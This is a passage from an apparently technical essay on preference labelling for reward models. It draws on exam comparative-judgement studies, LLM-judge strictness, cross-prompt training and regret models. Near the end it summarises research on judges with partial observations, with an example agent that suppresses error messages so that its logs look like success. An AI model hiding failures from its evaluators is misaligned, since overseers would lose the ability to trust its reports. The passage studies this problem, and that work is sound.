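This is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the 36 actual boundaries had moved by more than three marks between sittings, and 12 hadn't moved at all, so anyone who assumed that the papers were equally hard would have come within three marks every time. The board had also set those boundaries mainly with statistics that keep the national distribution of grades steady, so the boundaries may not have reflected the papers' difficulty. Benton, Gill and colleagues accept that the trials can show only that the judges' recommendations are plausible. OCR nevertheless used judges to help set boundaries for seven papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had left it without its usual statistics.

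Curcin and Lee, who work for Ofqual, the examinations regulator in England, had a better benchmark. Every year, over 6,000 pupils aged 16 take the National Reference Test in English, and a similar number take it in mathematics. Each subject has eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them, so a version of the Rasch model can put all the booklets on one scale. Curcin and Lee chose three pairs of mathematics booklets and one pair of English booklets, from which they used only the writing tasks. The two booklets in each pair had no questions in common. In 17 exercises, 24 examiners in each subject compared scripts after deciding for themselves which booklet was harder.

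The English booklets were equally difficult, and the judges' figures were within one mark out of 25 on average. In mathematics, the average error was nearly two marks out of 50 with simplified pairs, and about one mark when each script appeared in many comparisons. The true difficulty of the mathematics booklets differed by at most about two marks, so assuming they were equally hard would never have been wrong by more than that.

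Curcin and Lee looked for bias at the few grade boundaries where two mathematics booklets differed by more than 1.5 marks. They had labelled the booklets in each pair A and B. Where B was easier, the judges' choices made it look harder. Where B was harder, the results from simplified pairs roughly matched the benchmark, but with repeated comparisons the judges allowed for too little of the difference. The judges didn't know the labels, so this contrast must come from the booklets, the scripts or chance.

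There were too few of these boundaries to measure the bias precisely. But when Curcin and Lee repeated exercises with different judges and a different selection or pairing of scripts, the results in mathematics usually changed by only about one mark. Two panels can therefore agree closely and still make the same mistake. Curcin and Lee also note that the booklets had very similar content and difficulty, which should have made the task as easy as possible.

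### How judges compare two papers

Judges are supposed to form an overall impression of each script and adjust it for the difficulty of the questions. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) watched ten examiners by video for 30 to 40 minutes each and asked them to think aloud while they ranked sets of four physical education scripts, two from 2018 and two from 2019. Most of the questions needed short or medium-length answers.

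The researchers had told the judges not to re-mark the scripts, but three added up the marks for each script anyway, and one of those three used no other method. Only one judge relied entirely on an overall impression, and the other six mixed the two approaches. One judge admitted, "I know it says don't mark it, but…" and kept a pen and paper for noting marks.

A judge who ranks scripts by their total marks makes no allowance for difficulty. In a survey after the exercise, one judge described comparing scripts by the number of correct answers, but felt uncomfortable because the papers might not have been equally hard. Another found it difficult to ignore that one paper was slightly harder, although judges were supposed to take difficulty into account. Leech and Chambers question whether all judges even try to adjust for difficulty. However, the two papers had similar grade boundaries, so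 counting marks would have done little harm here.

Other judges seem to re-mark the scripts and then apply a fixed correction. With one exception, a judge in the science experiment chose the script from the harder paper whenever it had at least four more marks than the other script, and rejected it otherwise. This judge seems to have decided in advance that the harder paper was about four marks easier than the other, when it was actually 5.4 marks harder.

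The usual checks on judges don't catch this kind of mistake. Researchers measure how closely each judge's choices follow the difference in marks, and may exclude a judge whose choices follow it unusually loosely. Curcin and Lee excluded one judge from each of seven exercises for this reason. But of the five science judges, the one with the four-mark correction followed the marks most closely. A judge who agrees with the marks can recognise better work, but may still make the wrong allowance for the paper's difficulty.

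Leech and Chambers also drew on surveys of 108 judges from several exercises. Most found the task at least fairly straightforward, although only 9 of 17 did when their choices would affect real grades. Many struggled when each script was better in a different way, such as when one English candidate did well in reading and another in writing. The mathematics judges in the Cambridge experiment had the same difficulty, and most decided by looking at the harder questions near the end of the paper.

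This gives extra credit for difficult work, but it doesn't allow for the difficulty of a whole paper. Candidates already earn marks for a correct answer to a hard question, and the judge then gives them credit for it again. An experiment with chemistry scripts found signs of this. Researchers changed where candidates had earned their marks while keeping the total the same. Six judges preferred scripts that did better on hard questions and worse on easy ones, by the equivalent of 1.4 marks out of 60. The effect varied considerably between scripts.

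### Handwriting and blank answers

In the same chemistry experiment, judges penalised blanks more than wrong answers, by the equivalent of 2.1 marks, even though both score zero. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested this again with the physical education scripts. Volunteers copied out 30 scripts by hand in two versions that differed in only one respect, and rewrote another ten in more legible handwriting. The changes weren't supposed to affect a script's mark. Each of the ten judges saw only one version of each script.

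| Change to the script | Effect in marks out of 60 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tidier appearance, with no crossings out or insertions | +1.0 | 0.78 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | 0.44 |
| More legible handwriting | +4.7 | 0.054 |
| Some wrong answers replaced with blanks | −5.2 | 0.026 |

Each row comes from only ten pairs of scripts, so the estimates are rough. For blanks, the 95 percent interval runs from about −10 to −1 marks. As a share of the maximum mark, a penalty of five marks out of 60 is nearly as large as the differences in difficulty between the papers in the Cambridge experiments. If candidates leave more questions blank on harder papers, this penalty would cancel part of any allowance that judges make for difficulty.

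Blanks and handwriting would also affect comparisons between answers to the same question, but they distort these comparisons less if both answers are equally likely to contain blanks. When the questions differ, a feature that is more common in answers to one question can shift the whole comparison in favour of the other.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how strictly 12 language models marked essays. All 12 scored 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school examination, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

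On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Yet all the models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 200 points off every essay, so it doesn't reflect differences in strictness. On the English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while two trained human markers differed by about 1 percent.

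Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of model versions or generations, and average scores shifted between older and newer models in all five, by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them more stable but not more accurate. Calibrating a model on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, it reduced the share of essays that a model wrongly failed from 56 to 10 percent. The Claude models in the study went up to version 4.6, so later models may be more or less strict.

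If one model scores every response, its overall strictness cancels when we subtract one score from another. It doesn't cancel if one model scores the arithmetic answers and another scores the proofs, or if the developer updates the model partway through scoring. Scores also aren't comparable across kinds of question if the model is stricter on some kinds than on others, which has the same effect as a prompt offset. Calibrating on arithmetic answers alone would not correct the model's strictness on proofs.

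A model must recognise difficulty before it can correct for it. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 language models rate how difficult medical examination questions are for examinees, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven of them also choose the harder of two questions, and see each pair in both orders to check whether the order affects their choice. This tests whether a model can judge the difficulty of questions, but not whether it would allow for that difficulty when comparing answers. In the Cambridge experiment, the science judges had trouble recognising difficulty, and some of the physical education judges may never have tried to allow for it.

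No published experiment appears to test both steps together in language models. The mathematics experiment would be easy to adapt. A researcher could give a language model the same pairs of half-scripts, without the marks, and find the difference in marks at which it chooses each half-script equally often. A difference of five marks would mean that the model had allowed fully for difficulty, and zero would mean that it had not allowed for it at all.

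Some answers are also harder to grade than others. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) reports that as answers get harder to grade, some models' accuracy drops sharply, while other models with similar overall accuracy decline more gradually. The difficult answers tend to be incomplete, poorly expressed or only partly consistent with the reference answer. An incomplete proof is likely to be harder to grade than "42", so a model's errors in comparing the two would come mostly from grading the proof.

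### From examiners to annotators

The examiners in these studies had several advantages over people who label responses for a reward model. They had experience marking the subject, worked from mark schemes, and compared papers that differed in difficulty by at most about 10 percent of the marks. Many had seen how large numbers of candidates coped with similar questions. An annotator comparing "42" with the incomplete proof may not know how many people could prove the theorem, and may not notice that a step is missing. Showing the annotator several other attempts at each prompt might help them judge how difficult it is.

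Examiners also needed to estimate only one number for each pair of papers, from 250 or more comparisons. Averaging that many comparisons removes much of the random disagreement, but not a preference for easier questions that most judges share. A reward model trained on cross-prompt labels would learn that preference. In the simple model with a separate weight for arithmetic prompts, labels from annotators who allowed too little for difficulty would push that weight up, and more labels of the same kind would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong value.

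The mathematics experiment gives an idea of the size of this error. A 65 percent preference for the easier half, when two performances are equally good, corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The sum outscored the proof by only 0.7. Annotators could favor the easier question more strongly than the examiners did, because the difference in difficulty between 17 + 25 and a theorem is much larger than the difference between the two halves of the mathematics paper.

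This is an error only if the developer wants scores that allow for difficulty. If the aim is to find acceptable answers, annotators who count what is right and wrong will give suitable labels. The developer therefore has to tell annotators whether to allow for difficulty, though the physical education judges show that people given the same instructions may still judge in different ways. Suppose half the annotators choose "42" because it is correct, and the other half choose the proof because it is impressive for such a hard problem. A Bradley-Terry model would give the two responses equal scores, even if every annotator had a clear preference.

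## Does training on comparisons between prompts give a better reward model?

If annotators misjudge difficulty as some examiners did, a reward model trained on their cross-prompt choices will learn the same mistake. Sun and colleagues still recommend collecting such choices, mainly to improve the ranking of responses to a single prompt rather than to get a common scale. They expect this improvement because they think annotators will label cross-prompt pairs more accurately than same-prompt pairs.

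The Bradley-Terry formula allows training on comparisons between responses to different prompts, because the loss needs only two scores and a label. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, ICLR 2025) found no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to one prompt.

### Wider gaps, more accurate labels

The argument assumes that annotators make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other. If Δ is the size of the gap between the two responses' true scores, the annotator picks the better response with probability ξ(Δ), which rises from about 0.5 towards 1 as the gap grows. In the Bradley-Terry model, ξ(Δ) is the sigmoid σ(Δ). The same function ξ applies to every pair, whether the responses answer the same prompt or different ones.

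When one language model answers the same prompt twice, the two responses are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes. Suppose the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5. The difference between two of them has a variance of 1, and annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly on average. Now suppose the prompts' mean scores also vary, again with a variance of 0.5. The difference between two responses to different prompts then has a variance of 2, and accuracy rises to 72.5 percent. (The 2024 paper gives 67.5 percent for a response variance of 1, but its own formula gives 72.5 percent there. The paper seems to have overlooked that subtracting two independent scores doubles the variance.)

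Sun and colleagues prove two general results. In Proposition 10, they assume that each prompt's scores are normally distributed, with a mean and variance that may depend on the prompt. They show that the average score gap between responses to two randomly chosen prompts is then at least as large as the average gap between two responses to one randomly chosen prompt.

Theorem 11 extends this from gaps to label accuracy:

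average of ξ(|r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|) ≤ average of ξ(|r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)|)

It lets the score distributions have any symmetric, single-peaked shape, as long as the shape is the same for every prompt and only the centre and width differ. It also requires ξ to be smooth and concave, so each extra point of gap adds less accuracy than the one before.

In the first part of the proof, the two prompts have different average scores. Their responses' scores then differ by more on average, which makes the labels more accurate. In the second part, the scores have different spreads, and comparing across prompts helps for the same reason. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 for one prompt and 3 for the other, same-prompt differences have standard deviations of 1.4 and 4.2, which average 2.8, while cross-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 3.2.

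The proof assumes that the difference between two scores has a distribution of the same shape as a single score's, with a standard deviation √2 times as large. That is true of normal distributions but not of most others. The theorem's conclusion is still correct, and holds for score distributions of any shape when ξ is concave, because of a result by George Pólya about convex functions.

### Half the variation is between prompts

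In the example, the variance of the cross-prompt difference is 2, and half of it comes from the prompts' different averages. That half is irrelevant to which of two answers to one prompt is better. So although the annotator is right more often about cross-prompt pairs than same-prompt pairs, the cross-prompt labels are a slightly worse guide to the ranking within each prompt. They favour the response that did better relative to its own prompt's average about 65 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for same-prompt labels.

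The between-prompt half is useful to a developer who wants a common scale, because same-prompt labels contain no direct information about that scale. It can also improve same-prompt rankings if the same features explain both kinds of difference. Suppose some prompts get worse answers because the language model makes more factual errors on them. Comparing those answers with accurate answers to other prompts trains the reward model to penalise errors, which can also help it rank answers to the same prompt. If the averages differ only because some prompts are harder, the comparisons don't improve same-prompt rankings in this way.

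Accurate labels can also be uninformative. An annotator will almost always prefer a flawless answer to gibberish, so the label adds very little to what the reward model already predicts. Sun and colleagues conclude from their own error bound that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability changes the estimated reward gap by about 0.05 if the true gap is 1, but by about 0.22 if the true gap is 3.

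### Experiments with a simulated annotator

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels on responses from six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, and three versions of these that the researchers had fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4. The prompts came from two data sets published by Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with about 42,000 training prompts each.

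In the same-prompt condition, the annotator compared two random responses to one prompt. In the cross-prompt condition, it compared two random responses from the whole data set. The main experiments used 40,000 labels in each condition.

The researchers used a released reward model, which they called the golden reward model, as the annotator. They treated its scores as the true quality of the responses and added mistakes by choosing the higher-scored response with probability σ(Δ). They then trained three types of small reward model on the labels. One was a Bradley-Terry network. The other two, a neural network and a set of decision trees, were classifiers that learned only whether each response had won or lost its comparison.

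Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts, and the golden reward model scored its picks. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels made better picks on both data sets. The paper calls the improvement substantial but reports its size only in charts.

Two more conditions tested whether the improvement came from wider score gaps. In both, the golden reward model ranked ten responses to each prompt. One condition used the middle two responses, and the other used the best and worst.

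| Responses kept for each prompt | Result of same-prompt labels | Effect of switching to cross-prompt labels |
|---|---|---|
| Middle two of ten | Often too little information to improve the picks | Large improvement |
| Best and worst of ten | Useful reward models | Little difference |

Across the experiments, cross-prompt labels helped most when the same-prompt pairs had similar scores. Random same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as those between the middle two responses, so cross-prompt labels may also help with ordinary preference data. But the second row suggests that developers could take a simpler approach by collecting more varied responses to each prompt, perhaps from several language models, and still asking annotators which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The researchers point out that picking exactly the best and worst responses would require a good reward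 model in advance.

Best-of-500 selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so these results don't show whether cross-prompt training produced a common scale. The golden scores would have made this easy to test by checking whether the trained models ranked responses to different prompts in the same order as the golden model.

The simulated annotator also had a common scale, because it scored every response and compared the scores. If the golden model had learned from same-prompt pairs, as most reward models do, its offsets between prompts were by-products of training, but the cross-prompt labels included them as if they were real differences in quality. The new reward models could still benefit from imitating the golden model. People may not have such a consistent scale for a reward model to learn.

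### Which pairs are worth labelling?

With 40,000 prompts and two responses to each, an annotator could compare about 3.2 billion pairs, nearly all of them across prompts. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, studied how to choose among so many. They used Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's unknown weights. For a reward model with one feature, a label provides

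information = (difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. If the feature's weight is 1, a difference of 1 provides 0.20 units of information, a difference of 2.4 provides 0.44, and a difference of 5 provides only 0.17. The most useful pair has a fairly large gap, but not so large that the result is obvious. Shen and colleagues compare the obvious case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

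When responses are scored on several features, two responses can differ greatly and still have nearly equal scores, because each is better in some respects. Such pairs are very informative, and there are many more of them across prompts than within a single prompt. Only cross-prompt labels can provide information about the weight of a feature that all responses to a prompt share, such as being about arithmetic.

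Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on three language models and the same two Anthropic data sets. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each. This gave 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs and, counting both orders, about 25 million cross-prompt pairs. They used each method to select a batch from a random sample of 20,000 pairs, then labelled the batch with the golden reward model.

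The best method, D-optimal design, selects the batch that determines all the weights together most precisely. In most settings, cross-prompt labels reduced the number of labels each of the eight methods needed to train a reward model of a given quality. The improvement was largest for a method that picks the pairs whose predicted result is closest to 50–50, probably because such pairs are often near-duplicates within a prompt but can be very different texts across prompts.

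Both of the study's measures again tested rankings within a prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that responses to two prompts should be comparable if the prompts differ by a word but have the same meaning. However, they accept that what counts as a good response could change so sharply between prompts that a reward function learned on some would not help with others.

### If annotators favour easy prompts

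Theorem 11 assumes that a cross-prompt judgement is no harder than a same-prompt judgement with the same gap. If annotators are less consistent across prompts, this can be modelled as shrinking every cross-prompt gap. In the normal example, shrinking these gaps by 29 percent removes the gain in accuracy, because it cuts the variance of the difference from 2 back to 1.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by a factor that represents the annotator's attention. It finds that the information in a label about a close pair is proportional to the square of that factor. If comparing across prompts halved the annotator's attention, a developer would need about four times as many labels to get the same information.

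Annotators may also share a bias towards easy prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the responses to both kinds are equally good by the developer's standard. Annotators, however, judge every answer to an easy prompt as if it were 0.6 points better, about the bias estimated for the mathematics examiners. They choose the easy prompt's answer with probability

σ(r(easy) − r(hard) + 0.6)

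A Bradley-Terry model can fit these choices perfectly by adding 0.6 to every score for an easy prompt. It would also correctly predict new labels from the same annotators, so a developer who tested it only on such labels would not notice the bias.

The bias would affect a filter, however. If true scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and the filter keeps the top 30 percent of the whole pool, it will keep about 40 percent of the answers to easy prompts and 20 percent of those to hard ones, instead of 30 percent of each. Best-of-n selection would make the same choices with or without the bias, so the experiments by Sun and colleagues could not have detected it.

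The bias can also affect same-prompt rankings if the reward model can't represent it as a separate offset. Suppose answers average 100 words for easy prompts and 300 for hard ones. A reward model with no feature for difficulty could fit the annotators' preference for answers to easy prompts by subtracting up to 0.3 points per 100 words. It would then score shorter answers to the same prompt higher, even if the annotators didn't care about length. Same-prompt labels would correct this penalty, which is a reason to keep some in the training set.

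### Contrasts that nobody judged

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) created cross-prompt training pairs without new annotation in *Relative Preference Optimization*. Their method, RPO, is a variant of DPO that takes ordinary same-prompt labels and contrasts each winning response with the losing responses to the other prompts in the same training batch.

Training on comparisons between prompts assumes that a winner for one prompt should outrank a loser for another. This can fail when a good response lost to a better one or a poor response beat a worse one. RPO therefore gives more weight to comparisons between responses to similar prompts. The weight is proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the two prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). A lower τ concentrates the weight on closer prompts.

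Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the data set:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.3% |
| RPO, all contrasts weighted equally | 68.4% |
| RPO, 80 percent of the weight on same-prompt pairs | 69.9% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, winners and losers shuffled separately | 75.0% |
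| RPO, weighted by similarity, same-prompt pairs kept together | 78.5% |

The researchers conclude that contrasts help only when the prompts are related, but the evidence is limited. The win rates are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 prompts and a standard error of nearly three points each. The best RPO version beat DPO by only 1.6 points on summarisation. On the dialogue data with Llama 2 models, the best RPO version beat DPO by 5.1 points at 7B and 9.4 points at 13B.

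It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from related prompts. Each GPU handled eight prompts at a time. If all eight were unrelated, with a distance of 1 between any two prompts, the best RPO version (τ = 0.5) would still put almost half of its weight on cross-prompt contrasts. The weights also multiply the score gap inside the loss, which changes how strongly training pushes apart the two scores in each pair, even for same-prompt pairs.

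RPO also leaves out the second term of DPO's full reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). That term cancels when the two responses share a prompt, but not when their prompts differ. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts should have similar values of Z and that the weights limit the error for less similar prompts, but they list the omission as a limitation. Without the term, RPO compares how much training has changed the probability of each response, which isn't a measure of the response's quality. RPO may still be a useful way to train a language model, but its results don't show that scores for different prompts are comparable.

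### What people did when asked

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked people to compare responses to different prompts. They used Reddit posts with summaries, and questions with answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each prompt, they selected one of two responses at random and paired it with a response to another prompt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided which response was more accurate, coherent and harmless, or marked the two as equal. Two workers judged each pair. The researchers collected 2,000 human comparisons, including same-prompt ones, as well as labels from ChatGPT.

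| Agreement | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Between people, helpfulness | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Between people and ChatGPT, summaries | 63% | 60% |
| Between people and ChatGPT, helpfulness | 72% | 71% |

Theorem 11 predicts that cross-prompt labels are more accurate, so two annotators should agree on them more often. In the normal example, agreement would rise from 59 to 64 percent. Agreement instead fell in every row of the table, although most of the differences are small and the option of marking a tie complicates the comparison with theory. The largest drop was for summaries, even though every prompt set the same task. To compare summaries of different posts, an annotator has to read two posts instead of one, which probably takes longer and may lead to more mistakes. An experiment that compares the two kinds of data by number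 of labels doesn't count that extra time.

When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, however, annotators still preferred one of them in 71 percent of cases. In one example where both had lost, one response suggested a bath for a dog that kept scratching, and the other refused to give a chili recipe. The annotator preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

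When annotators compared a response that had won its earlier comparison with one that had lost, they chose the loser 19 percent of the time and called the pair equal 28 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues were surprised and concluded that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. But a common scale would produce the same pattern. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, A2 lost to A1 but still had a higher original score than B1, which had won its comparison. To show that context changed people's preferences, the researchers would need to find choices that no single set of scores could explain.

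The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on labels from ChatGPT, using joint preference optimization (JPO). JPO replaces the probability that DPO uses, that of a response given its prompt, with the probability of the prompt and response together. This adds a prompt offset, β log(π(x) / π_ref(x)), to the implicit reward. Training can therefore fit a cross-prompt label partly by raising the probability the language model assigns to one prompt, which need not improve its answers.

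JPO's answers beat the reference answers more often than DPO's did, by 5.2 percentage points on summaries and 3.3 on helpfulness. But JPO trained on about twice as many comparisons, because the researchers added cross-prompt labels to the same-prompt ones. When both methods trained on the same number of summary comparisons, JPO won 71.9 percent of the time with an even mix of the two kinds of label, 4.2 points more than DPO. With only cross-prompt labels, it won 71.7 percent. These results suggest that cross-prompt labels can replace same-prompt labels without making the answers worse, at least when all prompts set the same task. ChatGPT supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether human cross-prompt labels would work as well or whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

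Bansal and colleagues expect some comparisons to be much harder, such as comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. They suggest limiting comparisons to similar instructions. That would make judging easier, but the labels would then determine the reward offset between arithmetic and proof prompts only if a chain of comparisons between similar prompts connected them.

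## What if the compared pieces start from different situations or rest on different information?

Even on the same task, one agent may begin closer to its goal than another, or one language model may have better documents to answer from. An early example of this problem involved videos of agents.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips lasting one to two seconds. They didn't assume that they could put an agent in any state they liked, so the two clips generally began in different states. Their reward model gave each step of a clip a reward, and they applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals:

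P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

These choices link different states, as cross-prompt comparisons link different prompts. But a clip can look good only because it started in a favorable state. If a Pong clip starts with the ball already flying past the opponent, the agent wins a point without doing anything.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the different starts made people's choices harder to interpret. They told people judging Atari clips to choose the one in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including any extra lives it had. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, judges could treat its play as average. These instructions remove some of the advantage of a good start, but the Pong agent still gets credit for its point. Judges also seem to have looked beyond the events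 in the clip, since in the racing game Enduro they tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars.

### Outcomes and decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two models of what people judge in a clip. The formula above assumes that they judge its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge its regret, which measures how far the agent's moves fell short of the best available ones. Let V*(s) be the total reward an agent can still collect from state s by acting as well as possible. If every move has a predictable effect, then

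regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move and earns 50 for reaching its destination. One van starts one cell away from its destination, drives in the wrong direction, comes back and then enters. Another starts ten cells away and makes three moves straight towards its destination before the clip ends.

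| | Van that dawdles nearby | Van that drives straight from far away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 50 − 3 = 47 | −3 |
| V* at the start | 49 | 40 |
| V* at the end | 0 | 43 |
| Regret | 49 − (47 + 0) = 2 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

If people judge by partial return, they will almost always choose the dawdling van, because its partial return is 50 points higher. If they judge by regret, they will choose the other van 88 percent of the time.

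Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, studied a third model, the bootstrapped return, in which people add the reward in the clip to the reward they expect afterwards. If their expectations are correct, the dawdling van still wins, 47 to 40, because starting nine cells closer was worth 9 points and it wasted only 2. To correct for an unequal start, a judge who looks ahead must also subtract the value of the starting position, as regret does.

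A response runs to the end of its task, so its regret is the best possible score for the prompt minus the score it gets. For two responses to the same prompt, the best possible score cancels, so partial return and regret predict the same choices. We therefore can't tell from ordinary preference labels whether annotators use partial return or regret.

Comparisons across prompts can show this, but what they measure depends on how annotators judge. An annotator who judges by regret considers how close each answer comes to the best possible answer to its prompt, so they will tend to prefer "42" to the incomplete proof. Any prompt offset cancels, as it does in same-prompt comparisons. These annotators' cross-prompt labels would put the best possible answer to every prompt at zero, so they would not show whether one prompt's best answer is better than another's.

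Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when developers assume partial return but people judge by regret, the trained model approximates the advantage of each action. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available in that state. An advantage of zero means that the agent could not have acted better, whether its situation was good or hopeless. The researchers argue that the reward models used to train ChatGPT and similar systems can be understood as approximating advantage.

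### What each kind of judgement can identify

Knox and colleagues call a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited labels on all pairs of clips of a given length are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Clips made up entirely of best moves have zero regret and every other clip has more, so the labels show which moves are best in each state.

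They also prove that the partial return model can fail in three situations. In the first, judges never make mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins 11. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win were only 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5. Either way, a judge who compares outcomes will always prefer winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so the labels can't show whether the gamble is worthwhile.

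Partial return can also fail when an agent's behaviour affects how long the task lasts. If the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, it should hurry. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal. The third failure occurs with single-step clips, which are usual in language model training. Comparing such clips can't show how much less a later reward should count than an immediate one, although this can change which behaviour is best.

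The regret result is about the best behaviour in each situation, so it doesn't provide a common scale for comparing quality across situations. In a task where each move has a predictable outcome, potential shaping, a reward change described by Skalse and colleagues, can make one starting state look much more valuable than another without changing any clip's regret.

### Which model fits people's choices?

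Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They taught the participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, and smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

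The regret model predicted individual choices better than the partial return model, but both predicted them poorly. On preferences held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57 percent to the choice a person made, and the partial return model about 54 percent.

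Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (a correlation of at least 0.3). This analysis combined the values of the start and end states into one number, so it doesn't show whether people allowed for a good start. They may have judged mainly by where the van ended up.

When labels were scarce, at about 18 to 90 preferences, training with the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than training with the partial return model. With about 180 or more, training with either model always produced it. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs to help the partial return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

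Developers may also be able to influence which quantity people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to calculate either partial return or regret, and their choices moved towards the quantity they had learned. When people judged clips from a new game, training in partial return still influenced their choices but training in regret did not, possibly because calculating regret had tired them.

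In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question. They asked some people which path had "better immediate outcomes" and others which reflected "better decision-making". The effects were small, and only that of the question about outcomes was statistically significant. The paper assumes that both clips in a pair begin in the same state, so these experiments don't test whether instructions help judges allow for unequal starts.

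Regret also depends on what the judge believes. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person who wants an agent to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that an agent that exits on the left reappears on the right. This person will approve of moves to the left. An algorithm that uses the real map, and is designed as if the person knew it too, will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake. If the algorithm instead fits a bootstrapped return, it learns the rewards and the person's expectations as two separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the person's goals even when the expectations are wrong.

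### When the judge sees less than the writer

Language models may answer the same question from different search results or after different conversations. Their prompts then differ, because the prompt x includes everything a model reads. But a judge may see only the question and the two answers.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from language models, nearly all of which could search the web. The version of sonar-pro that could use a large amount of search material won 63.9 percent of its comparisons on average, while the version with a medium amount won 57.6 percent. Some of those wins presumably came from the information the model had rather than from how well it used it. Two versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of material showed no significant difference.

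Users also seem to have had trouble judging whether the sources supported the answers. In an analysis of about 800 conversations, the number of irrelevant citations was almost as strongly associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.273) as the number of citations that supported the claims beside them (0.285). This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that irrelevant citations won votes.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such judges' choices can reveal. In their model, the judge sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and compares expected values:

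P(observation 1 preferred) = σ(β × [expected value given observation 1 − expected value given observation 2])

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the judge sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, and a successful installation produces the same log either way. Suppose the judge thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and values an ordinary success at 6 and a success with suppressed messages at 4. The log then has an expected value of 5. It would also be 5 if the judge valued an ordinary success at 0 and one with suppressed messages at 10, so no number of labels can distinguish a judge who dislikes suppressed messages from one who strongly prefers them.

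Lang and colleagues put the judge's beliefs into a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible history. If G is the true value of each history, the values that fit unlimited labels are exactly those of the form

G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

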